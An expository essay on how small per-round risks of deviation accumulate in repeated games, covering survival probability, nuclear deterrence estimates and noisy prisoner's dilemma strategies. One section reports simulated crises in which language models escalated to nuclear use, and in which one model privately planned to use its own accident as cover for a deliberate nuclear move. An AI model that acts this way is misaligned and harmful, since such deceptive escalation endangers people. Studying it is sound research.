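# The Long-Run Probability of Coordination Failure When Agents Occasionally Deviate

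## How a small risk adds up over many rounds

A repeated game is one that the same agents, or agents from the same population, play over many rounds. Two firms that set their prices every Monday play a repeated game, and so do two states that decide each day not to launch their missiles. Over time, agents can settle on a pattern of actions that suits all of them, and they coordinate as long as they keep to it. But no real agent keeps to a pattern perfectly, because people misread signals, machines break down, and software that learns by trial and error sometimes tries the wrong thing. The risk of coordination failure in a single round may be too small to notice. Over a hundred thousand rounds, failure may become almost certain or the risk may stay small, depending on how the risk changes as play goes on and how one failure affects later rounds.

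### Two robots in a corridor

Two delivery robots sometimes meet in a narrow corridor. They can pass if each keeps to its own right or each keeps to its own left. Game theorists call this a coordination game because the robots only need to make matching choices. The first robot always keeps right. The second also keeps right, except that in each meeting it has a small probability ε of swerving left and causing a collision.

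The swerve is a deviation, meaning an action that departs from the coordinated pattern, whether by mistake, malfunction, exploration or intent. The probability ε is the deviation rate. A coordination failure occurs when the agents no longer play a mutually safe or cooperative pattern, for one round or longer. A safety violation is the harmful event that a guarantee rules out, in this case the collision. In the corridor as described, a single swerve causes both a coordination failure and a safety violation, but with small changes to the example these events can occur separately. If both robots swerved left in the same meeting, there would be two deviations but no coordination failure, because the robots would pass on the other side. If they had good brakes, a swerve might leave them stopped face to face, which is a coordination failure without a collision.

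Whether the robots can recover from a collision also matters. A collision that wrecks both robots is an absorbing failure, one from which the system never returns. If the robots bump, back up and carry on keeping right, the failure is recoverable. The wait for the first collision is the same in both cases, but recoverable failures can happen again, so their total effect depends on how often they happen and how long each repair takes. Suppose collisions come once in 1,000 rounds on average and clearing the corridor takes five rounds. The robots then lose about half a percent of all rounds. A building manager might well accept that loss, but it would still be false to promise that the robots never collide.

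### The survival formula

The hazard, h, is the probability of a safety violation in this round, given that none has happened before. In the simple corridor h equals ε and stays the same forever. To reach the end of T rounds unharmed, the robots must get through the first round, then the second, and so on, each time with probability 1 − h. The survival probability over the horizon T is therefore

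(1 − h)^T ≈ e^(−hT).

The approximation works because the logarithm of 1 − h is −h plus terms of order h², which are negligible when h is small. With h = 0.001, the chance of a collision is 9.5% by round 100, 63% by round 1,000 and over 99.99% by round 10,000. These percentages depend almost entirely on the product hT, so a hazard ten times smaller gives nearly the same percentages after ten times as many rounds.

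With a hazard of h per round, the mean wait for the first collision is 1/h, or 1,000 rounds here. This is the sum 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …, whose terms are the probabilities that the robots are still unharmed after 0 rounds, 1 round, 2 rounds and so on. Half of all such pairs have collided by round 693, and a pair that has passed safely 5,000 times still has a mean wait of 1,000 more rounds, because the hazard is the same in every round. The mean is therefore not a service life. To hold the chance of a collision to 1% over 10,000 rounds, an engineer needs a hazard of about one in a million per round.

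Since (1 − h)^T shrinks toward zero as T grows, the probability of never colliding is zero. Mathematicians say that a collision happens almost surely, meaning with probability one. An endless run of safe meetings is still conceivable, just as a fair coin could land heads forever, and there is no particular round by which a collision must have happened. But the result holds for any constant positive hazard, however small. *Sequences of events and their limits*, a set of probability lecture notes from Durham University, gives an example with a very small hazard, in which a monkey hits 50 typewriter keys at random, six at a time, until a block of six spells "banana". The chance per block is one in 15.6 billion. The probability that the monkey has still failed is 53% after ten billion blocks and 0.17% after a hundred billion.

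### Where the hazard comes from

Some deviations do no harm. If the first robot brakes in time in nine cases out of ten, a swerve causes a collision with probability q = 0.1, and the hazard per round is qε. With ε = 0.001, the mean wait for a collision is 10,000 rounds, compared with 1,000 if every swerve caused one. Halving q with better brakes reduces the hazard as much as halving ε with steadier steering.

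The hazard usually rises with the number of agents. If n agents deviate independently, and each deviation does harm by itself with probability q, the hazard is 1 − (1 − qε)^n, or roughly nqε when nqε is small. In the corridor, when both robots can swerve, a collision requires that exactly one of them does, so (with q back at 1) the hazard per meeting is 2ε(1 − ε), just under 0.002 for ε = 0.001. Suppose ten robots share the building, each of the 45 pairs meets once a day, and a round is one day. If the meetings are independent, at least one collision happens on 8.6% of days. Doubling the fleet to twenty robots makes 190 pairs and almost quadruples the hazard, to 32%.

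These calculations assume that robots deviate independently. A common cause is a single event or shared flaw that makes several agents deviate together, such as a software update that swaps left and right in every robot on the same night. That flaw would be harmless in the corridor, since all the robots would now keep left, but it would be dangerous in a system that relies on one agent to catch another's error. Whether a common cause raises or lowers the risk depends on how many deviations it takes to do damage. The rough figure nqε is then only an upper limit on the hazard, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their chances, whether or not the events are independent.

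### Hazards that change over time

Robots wear out, and robots also get repairs and better software. Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on stand for the hazards in successive rounds, each one conditional on a clean record up to that point. The probability of surviving T rounds is the product

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T).

This product is exact even if the outcome of each round depends on earlier ones, because each factor is already conditioned on the past. MIT's *Conditioning and Independence* (2018), lecture notes for a graduate course in probability, proves the multiplication rule for both finite and infinite sequences. The notes also include the result that, if every hazard is below one, the probability of surviving forever is positive exactly when the hazards have a finite sum.

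The proof uses the fact that 1 − x is at most e^(−x) for any x between 0 and 1. The probability of surviving T rounds is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the first T hazards, so if that sum grows without limit, the probability of survival goes to zero. Conversely, suppose the sum is finite. Then after some round n, the remaining hazards add up to less than one half, so a system that reaches round n has a better than even chance of never failing afterwards. The chance of reaching round n is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so the chance of surviving forever is also positive. This last step requires the proviso because a single round with hazard one makes failure certain, even if the sum is finite. If the hazards add up to H, the probability of surviving forever lies between 1 − H and e^(−H).

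If a robot's hazard in round t is 0.01/t, it falls to half its initial value by round 2 and to one in 100,000 by round 1,000. A collision is still certain eventually, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though slowly. If the hazard is 0.01/t² instead, the hazards sum to about 0.0164 and the robots have a 98.4% chance of never colliding. The table compares both cases with a constant hazard of 0.01.

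| Hazard in round t | Collision by round 100 | By round 10,000 | By round 1,000,000 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.01/t | 5.1% | 9.3% | 13.4% | 100% |
| 0.01/t² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The middle row shows that a collision can be certain eventually but unlikely within any practical period. Under a hazard of 0.01/t, the chance of a collision reaches one half only after some 7 × 10²⁹ rounds, which at one meeting per second is more than a trillion times the age of the universe. The mean wait is infinite. A constant hazard of 0.001 is a tenth of the improving robot's initial hazard, yet by round 144 its cumulative risk exceeds the improving robot's over a million rounds. The improving robot is therefore the better choice for a building with a twenty-year lease. The finite-sum rule can't be used to make this choice, because it only establishes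 that both robots are certain to fail eventually.

Another practical limitation of the rule is that no finite record of safe play can establish that the hazards have a finite sum. Whether the sum is finite depends on the tail of the sequence. Altering the first million hazards, as long as they stay below one, can change the size of the survival probability but not whether it is positive. Supporting the claim that the sum is finite therefore requires some understanding of why the risk falls. The sum is finite if the hazards decline by a constant factor each round, and arguments about nuclear deterrence depend on whether anything in practice makes them decline that way.

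### When the rounds depend on one another

The Borel–Cantelli lemma is closely related to the finite-sum rule, but it concerns whether events keep happening rather than whether they happen at all. It applies to any sequence of events, such as collisions in successive rounds when a collision doesn't end the process. If the probabilities of the events have a finite sum, then almost surely only finitely many of them occur. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then almost surely infinitely many occur. The first result holds without independence, but the second needs independence or a similar condition, and overlooking this is the most common mistake in reasoning about long-run risk.

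Suppose that one robot in a thousand leaves the factory with its left and right crossed, so that it collides in every round, while the others never collide. For a buyer who doesn't know which kind they have, the chance of a collision is 0.001 in every round. These chances have an infinite sum, yet with probability 99.9% no collision ever happens. (The example is adapted from MIT's notes, where the same event repeats in every round.) The buyer should instead add up the hazards, which are the chances of a collision in each round given that none has happened before. The hazard is 0.001 in round 1 and zero afterward, since a robot that passes once is a good one. The hazards sum to 0.001, and the finite-sum rule gives the right answer. Real uncertainty about a deviation rate is usually less extreme than this, and it also arises when estimating rare failures in fleets of AI agents.

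Durham University's notes add a stranger case. Each robot has a hidden bias X, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and collides in round n whenever X is below 1/n. The chance of a collision in round n is then 1/n, so the sum over all rounds is again infinite. But each robot eventually stops colliding for good. A robot with a bias of 0.02, for example, stops by round 50. Each robot therefore has finitely many collisions, even though the average number per robot across a large population has no upper limit.

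Examples like these show that the independence condition cannot simply be dropped, but it can be weakened. The conclusion the Durham notes draw from them, that the condition "cannot be relaxed", is therefore too strong. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved that pairwise independence is enough, and Biró and Curbelo (2020), in *Weak independence of events and the converse of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma*, collect a range of such conditions and work out which of them imply which others. When agents watch and react to each other, however, events are seldom independent even in pairs, so a conditional version is more useful for repeated games. A lemma in *Recurrence and transience of Rademacher series* (2022), a paper on random sums, states that if the chance of the event in each round, given the past, has a lower bound, and these bounds have an infinite sum, then the event happens infinitely often with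 probability one. The lower bound may even fail for some pasts, as long as the probabilities of those exceptions have a finite sum.

If the hazard never falls below some fixed positive number, whatever the surviving history, then a first violation is certain to happen eventually. This is true even if the agents learn, hold grudges, copy each other or break down in clusters, because every surviving history leads to another round with at least that much risk.

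Lecture notes on martingales from the University of Bristol prove a version of this result in which the floor applies to blocks of rounds rather than to each round. Suppose that, no matter what has happened so far, the chance of a violation within the next N rounds is at least p. Then the chance of surviving k blocks of N rounds is at most (1 − p)^k, and the mean wait is at most N/p rounds. For example, a robot serviced every 100 rounds might run perfectly for a while after each service and then become unreliable. If any stretch of 100 rounds carries at least a 5% risk of collision, a collision is eventually certain and the mean wait is at most 2,000 rounds. When N = 1, the bound is 1/p, which equals the mean wait for a constant hazard.

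The bound can be well above the true mean. In an example from the Bristol notes, a monkey types random letters from a 26-letter alphabet until it produces "ABRACADABRA". The bound allows a mean wait of about 4 × 10¹⁶ letters, roughly eleven times the true figure. It does, however, rule out an infinite mean wait, such as the one the hazard 0.01/t produces. Without a floor, infinite mean waits can occur even in simple settings. For example, a walker who steps left or right with equal chance will almost surely reach the point one step to the right of the start, but the mean time until that happens is infinite.

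The floor has to hold after every surviving history, which is a demanding condition. In the crossed robot example, one robot in a thousand collides in any given round, yet no floor exists, because a robot that survives the first round is no longer at risk.

### What discounting hides

Much of the theory of repeated games does not show this certainty because it discounts future payoffs. Payoffs over an infinite number of rounds may add up to infinity, so game theorists commonly multiply the payoff of each later round by a further factor of δ, a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor. *Infinitely Repeated Games* (Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham) gives two interpretations of this number. The agent may be impatient and care more about the near future than the far one. Or the agent may care about all rounds equally, but the game ends after any given round with probability 1 − δ. The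 two interpretations are equivalent for calculating payoffs but very different for safety.

Take the second reading, and let the robots' game continue with probability δ after each safe round. Call the chance of a collision before the game ends V. Either the collision comes in this round, with probability h, or the robots pass safely, the game goes on, and they face the same chance V again. So V = h + (1 − h)δV, which gives

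V = h/(1 − δ(1 − h)).

With h = 0.001, this probability is 9.1% for δ = 0.99, 50% for δ = 0.999, and 91% for δ = 0.9999. The formula gives the chance that the robots collide before the game ends on its own, so the result depends on whether the hazard h is large or small relative to 1 − δ, the chance that the game simply ends after any given round. At δ = 0.99, the game would last 100 rounds on average without a collision, and most games end before the robots collide. This is a fair measure of the risk if the game really does end, for example because a contract expires or the building closes.

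On the first reading, the robots keep meeting forever and a collision is certain. The same expression then measures how much that collision matters to an impatient agent at the start. At δ = 0.99, the prospect of it matters 9.1% as much as a collision in the first round, because later losses count for less. A loss in round 1,000, for example, counts about 0.004% as much as the same loss in the first round. The 9.1% is therefore not a probability of failure.

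Jackson and colleagues also define an undiscounted measure, the average payoff per round in the limit, which has the opposite problem. If the robots earn one unit in each safe round and nothing from an absorbing collision onwards, their average payoff over an infinite horizon is zero almost surely, even when the collision comes after a billion safe rounds. Discounted at δ = 0.99, the same robots score 0.91 on a scale where perpetual safety is worth one. I would not rely on either number alone to summarize their safety. The survival probability at a stated horizon is more informative than both.

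Neither number is much use as a measure of safety without the survival probability at a stated horizon.

In the model of Barlo and Ürgün (2011), *Stochastic Discounting in Repeated Games*, the discount factor, here the chance that the game continues, varies at random, and the players see its current value before they act. When it is very low, the threat of future punishment deters nobody, and players act as they would in a single round. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, they betray. Barlo and Ürgün argue that the factor will almost surely fall that low at some point, so runs of betrayal of any chosen length are bound to occur however patient the players are at first. They appeal to a maxim of the probabilist David Williams: "Whatever always stands a reasonable chance of happening, will almost surely happen". They add that players who start out patient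 enough can still achieve nearly cooperative payoffs, because such a distant breakdown hardly affects plans made at the start.

The maxim is sound, but it does not apply to this model. Barlo and Ürgün assume that the factor is a martingale, meaning that its expected value tomorrow always equals its value today. By a theorem in the University of Bristol's notes, if a martingale stays between 0 and 1 and is certain to reach some stopping point, its average value there equals its starting value. A factor that starts at 0.99 therefore cannot be certain to fall to 0.5, because its average value on arrival would be at most 0.5, not 0.99. By the same reasoning, the chance that it ever falls that far in an infinite game is at most 2%. Barlo and Ürgün give the example of an urn of good and bad balls, where each ball drawn is returned with another of its kind and the factor is the share of good balls.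 As the urn fills, each draw changes the share less. A collapse remains possible after every history, but the chances of it happening in each round, given that it has not happened already, add up to a finite sum.

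## Nuclear deterrence, where one failure ends the game

Two states with large nuclear arsenals play a repeated game in which each decides every round whether to launch. Both prefer restraint, because a first strike invites retaliation. But a state may prefer to launch if it believes, perhaps wrongly, that missiles are already on their way. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) lists weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and training tapes among the causes of past false alarms. A weapon may also go off by accident, an officer may launch without orders, or a leader may choose to attack because of a crisis.

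States might recover from a limited nuclear exchange, but a full-scale war would be an absorbing failure, like the collision that wrecks both robots. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, argued that such a war will eventually happen if large arsenals continue to exist. *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* (Graves, 2019) uses this claim as the starting point for a statistical estimate. By the finite-sum rule, Ellsberg is right if the yearly hazards add up to infinity and may be wrong if their sum is finite.

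### A risk that falls every year

Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, studied a model in which the annual risk of war starts at h and is multiplied by a reduction factor r < 1 each year. The annual risks h, hr, hr² and so on add up to h/(1 − r). Since this sum is finite, the eventual probability of war stays below one.

If the annual risk of war starts at 1% and falls by 10% a year (r = 0.9), the yearly risks sum to 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, so the eventual probability of war is between 9.5% and 10%. Multiplying the yearly chances of avoiding war and subtracting the product from 1 gives 9.5%. About two thirds of that risk falls in the first ten years.

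If the annual risk stays at 1%, war is eventually certain. Avenhaus and colleagues found that this is also true if the proportional reduction in risk shrinks at a constant rate. Suppose the risk falls by 10% after the first year, 9% after the second, 8.1% after the third, and so on. These reductions have a finite sum, so by the finite-sum rule the product 0.9 × 0.91 × 0.919 × … settles at about 0.358 instead of going to zero. The annual risk therefore never drops below about 0.358%, which makes war eventually certain.

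| How a 1% annual risk changes | War by year 10 | By year 100 | By year 1,000 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% every year | 6.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Falls by 10%, then 9%, then 8.1%, … | 6.9% | 33% | 97% | 100% |
| Stays at 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% | 100% |

After ten years the first two rows differ by less than one percentage point, so an observer could infer very little from a decade of steady improvement about which path the world was on.

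Failure isn't always certain when the percentage reductions in risk shrink over time. In the corridor example, the hazard of 0.01/t² falls by 75% after the first round and by only 2% after the hundredth, yet a collision may never happen. The outcome depends on how quickly the reductions shrink. Avenhaus and colleagues also stress that the reduction factor matters more than the starting risk. With a starting risk of 1% and an annual reduction of 10%, the eventual probability of failure is 9.5%. Halving the starting risk lowers that probability to 4.9%, while slowing the annual reduction to 1% raises it to 63%.

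The safe case requires annual risk to keep trending downward through every change of government and technology, although a few bad years would add to the total risk without making it infinite. A risk that starts at 1% and falls by 10% a year, for example, must be down to one in 3.4 million by year 100. Graves doubts that such a trend exists. He counts five nuclear-armed states in 1970 and nine in 2019, and concludes that any model with a constant or declining risk is probably wrong. The number of pairs among these states rose from ten to 36. Most of those pairs are not adversaries, so the count overstates the change, but it does not support a steady decline.

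### Hellman's chain of events

The starting risk is hard to estimate because nuclear-armed rivals have not yet fought a nuclear war. In 2008 Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, published a preliminary figure using a method from the nuclear power industry. The method breaks a disaster that has never happened into a chain of smaller events, some of which have happened. Hellman considered only one chain, in which a crisis over Cuba grows into a full-scale war, and explained the steps in course notes, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012).

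The first step is an event that could set off a crisis. Hellman counted three in the 50 years from 1960, or 6% a year: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defenses in Eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major Cuban crisis, so he put the chance of the second step, from such an event to a crisis, at one third. That gives a 2% chance of a crisis each year.

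For the third step, the crossing of the nuclear threshold, Hellman had to rely on opinion. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought they were about 1%. Hellman chose a range of 10% to 50% and discounted the optimists, since Kennedy's advisers had not known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes and had given little thought to Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. His final range for full-scale war, 0.02% to 0.5% a year, implies another 10% to 50% for the fourth step, from first nuclear use to full-scale war:

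- low end: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02% a year
- high end: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year

Adding a fourth initiating event that came to nothing would raise the first number to 8% and lower the second to one quarter, so the product would still be 2%. However many such events are listed, the first two steps amount to one Cuban crisis in 50 years. The probabilities at the remaining steps are matters of judgment. With Bundy's 1% at the third step, the low end of the range falls tenfold, to 0.002% a year.

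If the annual risk stays constant, Hellman's range implies a 2% to 39% chance of war within a century. He calls the range a lower bound because it leaves out every route to war except Cuba, but that holds only if the judged probabilities in the chain are not too high. In a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he puts the risk from all causes on the order of 1% a year. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, combined several kinds of estimate to get about 0.38% a year for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia and 1.1% for any nuclear war. The 0.38% figure is within Hellman's range, although it also covers wars that stay limited.

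### What the record can rule out

Defenders of deterrence answer that it has kept the peace for decades. The table shows the chance of 70 years without nuclear war and the chance of a nuclear war within a century, at several constant levels of risk.

| Constant annual risk | Chance of 70 years without war | Chance of war in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 99% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 70% | 39% |
| 1% | 49% | 63% |
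| 7% | 0.6% | 99.9% |

Seven decades without nuclear war are unsurprising at any risk up to 1% a year, so the record can't refute Hellman. It does rule out much higher constant risks. Graves checks the highest figure in his survey of published estimates, the 7% a year at the top of the range from Barrett and colleagues. At that constant risk, war would have been about 99% likely in the 70 years after the first Soviet test in 1949. The risk could still have been 7% or more in a single bad year.

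Hellman replies that the record contains more than an unbroken run of peaceful years. He compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means war. A coin that lands flat on tails 66 times looks safer than one that teeters on its edge before falling, and he thinks the coin teetered in 1962. By one account, a Soviet submarine captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo until another officer talked him out of it, and Hellman considers a 25% chance of launch a reasonable guess. But *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites other accounts in which the submarine never came close to firing. A near miss may also be evidence that safeguards work.

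In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) gave Kennedy's and Bundy's opinions equal weight, which made the initial chance of war in the Cuban crisis 21%. He lowered this to 7.5% because neither this crisis nor the others of the Cold War led to war. After adding false alarms and other mishaps, he estimated the risk of war over the 44 years of the Cold War at 44%, or 1.3% a year.

Much of that total depends on one night in September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five American missiles and reported it as a false alarm without hard evidence that it was one. Lundgren treats this as a failure of the Soviet system that one man happened to correct. Excluding the incident lowers his estimate of the risk from mishaps from 35% to 15%, and the Cold War total to about 27%. The lower estimates make more sense if Petrov was simply doing his job.

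### Estimates that rest on judgment

When someone dismissed Graves's method as "rank speculation", he replied that a person who refuses to speculate behaves as if the probability were negligible, which is also speculation, and unrealistic. That is a good argument against anyone who sets policy on the assumption that deterrence is safe, but it doesn't make any particular estimate trustworthy. In Graves's survey, the range from Barrett and colleagues is 0.0001% to 7% a year, a factor of 70,000.

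Baum and colleagues, facing the same difficulty, describe 14 ways a nuclear war could start and list 60 historical incidents, but decline to estimate probabilities because doing so would take "considerable guesswork". A government can still use their model to find weak points, but not to determine whether the annual risk is closer to 0.01% or 1%. Over a century, those rates give a 1% and a 63% chance of war, respectively.

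### Crises and calm years

The risk of nuclear war has clearly not been constant. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk between 1955 and 2021, which makes it about 80 times as dangerous as the average month. Barrett and colleagues describe one reason for such jumps. They assume that in calm times each side's leaders consider launching only after both satellites and radar indicate an attack, but that in a crisis one kind of sensor is enough. The same false alarm is then more likely to reach a leader, who is also readier to believe it.

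Hellman replies that nobody knows when the next crisis will come, so a constant average is the best guide to the future. This is reasonable if crises arrive at random. Suppose a crisis comes in 2% of years, one crisis in ten leads to war, and calm years carry no risk. For someone who can't foresee crises, the risk of war is 0.2% in every coming year. Once a crisis has begun, however, the risk is 10%, fifty times the average, and leaders who relied on the average would take far too much risk.

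Safe years between crises do not remove the long-run risk either. Suppose that every 50 years brings at least an even chance of a major crisis, whatever has happened before, and that each crisis carries at least Bundy's 1% chance of war. Every 50-year block then has at least a 0.5% chance of war, so war is certain eventually and the mean wait is at most 10,000 years. *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?* (Nye, 2022) describes the likelihood of nuclear war as a matter of both independent and interdependent probabilities. For example, leaders may learn caution from a near miss. The argument still holds in that case, provided the chance of war in each block never falls below 0.5%.

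The game could also end because states give up their weapons for good. If the chance of war is 0.5% each year and the chance of permanent disarmament is 1% after each peaceful year, the formula for a game that may stop gives a 33% chance that war comes first.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated crises with language models as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. A simulated crisis can be repeated to see how often it ends in war, unlike the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. In every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from a ladder of 30 actions, from surrender to strategic nuclear war. Nine games had a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

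Payne built accidents into the rules. Whenever a model chose nuclear signaling or anything above it, the game had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of moving the action one to three rungs up the escalation ladder, with the chance depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. Only the affected side knew that this was an accident, so the other side had to guess the intent behind the action it saw.

Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. That figure mostly reflects the rules, since two sides that each spend ten turns at nuclear levels with a 10% accident rate have an 88% chance of at least one. What the accidents did is more informative. A side reached strategic nuclear war three times, and two of those cases were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game, one rung below the top, and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, three rungs below. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately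 in the third case. (A few of Payne's footnotes credit GPT-5.2 with choosing it too, but his main text is clear that it did not.)

An accident could move an action by at most three rungs, so it could cause all-out war only when a model had already climbed to one of the three rungs just below the top. A model that stayed at conventional force or low-level nuclear threats could not cause all-out war by accident. In the corridor's terms, the accident rate is ε, and the models' choices determined q, the chance that a deviation does harm. The models often climbed higher. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose a concession. The rules let a side disclose an accident in its public statements, but Payne quotes several passages in which models planned to exploit the confusion. In one, Claude reasoned privately that its own accident gave it cover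 for a deliberate nuclear move.

These games can't be used to estimate a hazard for real deterrence. Payne chose the accident rates himself, ran no matching set of games without accidents, and acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Both accidental wars also occurred in scenarios whose instructions encouraged escalation. In one, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in the other, that "all options must be considered". *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all the games were in English and asks whether other languages might strengthen restraint. However, models have also been ready to escalate under rules other than Payne's. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame experiment in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear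 use.

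## The prisoner's dilemma with mistakes, where cooperation can be repaired

Most broken agreements do less damage than a nuclear war. A supplier who ships late one month can ship on time the next, and the buyer can decide whether to keep ordering. Game theorists study such relationships with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a betrayal does harm but leaves both players free to carry on. If players make mistakes at a constant rate, a first mistake is as certain as war is under a constant annual risk. But cooperation may resume afterwards, depending on how the players respond.

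In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. For c = 1 and b = 3, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's listed first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does. In a single round, two self-interested players therefore both defect and earn 0, although each would have earned 2 if both had cooperated. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because a partner can later respond to a defection.

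Now suppose each player's intended action flips to the opposite one with probability ε, independently of the other player's. Both players see the resulting actions, but neither knows what the other intended. If they instead had to infer each other's actions from ambiguous signals, punishment could begin even though nobody had deviated. With ε = 0.01, at least one action flips in 1.99% of rounds, so two players who intend to cooperate make their first mistake after about 50 rounds on average.

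### What one mistake sets off

The table shows what two players with the same strategy choose next, given their actions in the last round. Each choice then flips with probability ε.

| Last round | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Both cooperate, if nobody has ever defected | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
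| One defected | Both defect | They swap actions | The defector cooperates; the partner forgives with probability g, otherwise defects | Both defect |
| Both defected | Both defect | Both defect | Each cooperates with probability g | Both cooperate |

Each column describes a Markov chain, a random process in which the chances for the next round depend only on the current state. (For grim trigger, the state must include whether anyone has ever defected.)

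Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects and then defects forever, so the first mistake ends cooperation permanently. This happens after about 1/(2ε) rounds on average. For ε = 0.01, that is about 50 rounds, and only 13% of pairs of grim trigger players are still cooperating after 100 rounds.

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. When both players use it and one defects by mistake, the partner defects in the next round, while the first player copies the partner's earlier cooperation. They keep taking turns defecting until another mistake, which is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation.

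In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes. Every action copies the partner's action from the round before, so the two actions in any round belong to two separate chains of copying. Each chain flips with probability ε per round, and after many rounds it is equally likely to be at cooperation or defection. The chance that both players cooperate in round n is

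((1 + (1 − 2ε)^n)/2)².

For ε = 0.01, the probability of mutual cooperation is 47% in round 50, 32% in round 100 and 26% in round 200. Making ε a hundred times smaller slows the decline by a factor of about a hundred, but the limit is still 25%. At ε = 0.01, a pair that leaves mutual cooperation takes about 150 rounds on average to return.

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after the other player cooperates and forgives a defection with probability g. If g = 1/3, a mistaken defection leads to two more on average. Each chain of copying is at defection for a share ε/(2ε + g(1 − 2ε)) of the time, which is 2.9% for g = 1/3 and ε = 0.01. Both players then cooperate in 94.3% of rounds.

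Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action after a payoff of 2 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 0 or −1. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reported its unexpected success in simulated evolution and called it Pavlov. When one player defects by mistake, the victim earns −1 and switches to defection, while the other earns 3 and keeps defecting. Both then earn 0 and switch back to cooperation, two rounds after the mistake. For ε = 0.01, both players cooperate in 96.1% of rounds.

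Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, state that generous tit-for-tat corrects mistakes less efficiently than win-stay, lose-shift. That depends on g, the probability that generous tit-for-tat cooperates after the other player defects. Under win-stay, lose-shift, an isolated mistake leads to three defections: the mistake itself and one by each player in the next round. Under generous tit-for-tat, it leads to an average of 1/g defections, which is fewer than three when g is above 1/3.

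### Repair and the first bad round

Repair increases the share of cooperative rounds but, as with the robots in the corridor, does not delay the first failure. The mean wait for the first defection is 50 rounds under all four strategies, so forgiveness cannot help if a single defection is catastrophic. Forgiveness can also come too late when defection destroys something the players share, such as a stock of fish.

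Some disasters happen only when both players defect at once. If two guards watch the same door and defecting means leaving the post, the door is unguarded only when both are away. The table, calculated for ε = 0.01 and g = 1/3, shows that the strategies differ greatly in how often both players defect at once.

| Strategy, against a copy of itself | Mean rounds to first defection | Mean rounds to first mutual defection | Long-run share of rounds with mutual cooperation |
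|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 50 | 51 | 0.01% |
| Tit-for-tat | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 50 | 2,200 | 94.3% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 50 | 51 | 96.1% |

Win-stay, lose-shift has the highest share of cooperative rounds, but it repairs a mistake by having both players defect, so it leaves the door unguarded almost as soon as grim trigger does. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates slightly less often but keeps at least one guard at the door about forty times as long. A designer who compared the strategies only by average cooperation would choose win-stay, lose-shift, which is the wrong one for keeping the door guarded.

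Two guards who never retaliated would do better still, with a mean wait of 10,000 rounds, because both would have to slip in the same round. But a partner could exploit such a guard forever.

### How much forgiveness a strategy can afford

Against generous tit-for-tat, a player who defects saves c now but lowers the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round by (1 − g)(1 − 2ε). In a long game, defection therefore does not pay as long as

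(1 − g)(1 − 2ε)b > c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, g can be as high as 0.66. If the game continues after each round with probability δ < 1, the left side is multiplied by δ, which lowers the maximum g.

A constant defector gets the better of win-stay, lose-shift in every second round. The victim earns 0 or −1 each time and keeps switching, so the defector averages b/2 per round. Two cooperating players earn b − c each, which is more than b/2 if b is greater than 2c. Mistakes and the chance that the game ends make the condition stricter. Defecting from win-stay, lose-shift is unprofitable only if

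b/c > 1 + 1/(δ(1 − 2ε)²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ close to 1, the ratio must exceed 2.04.

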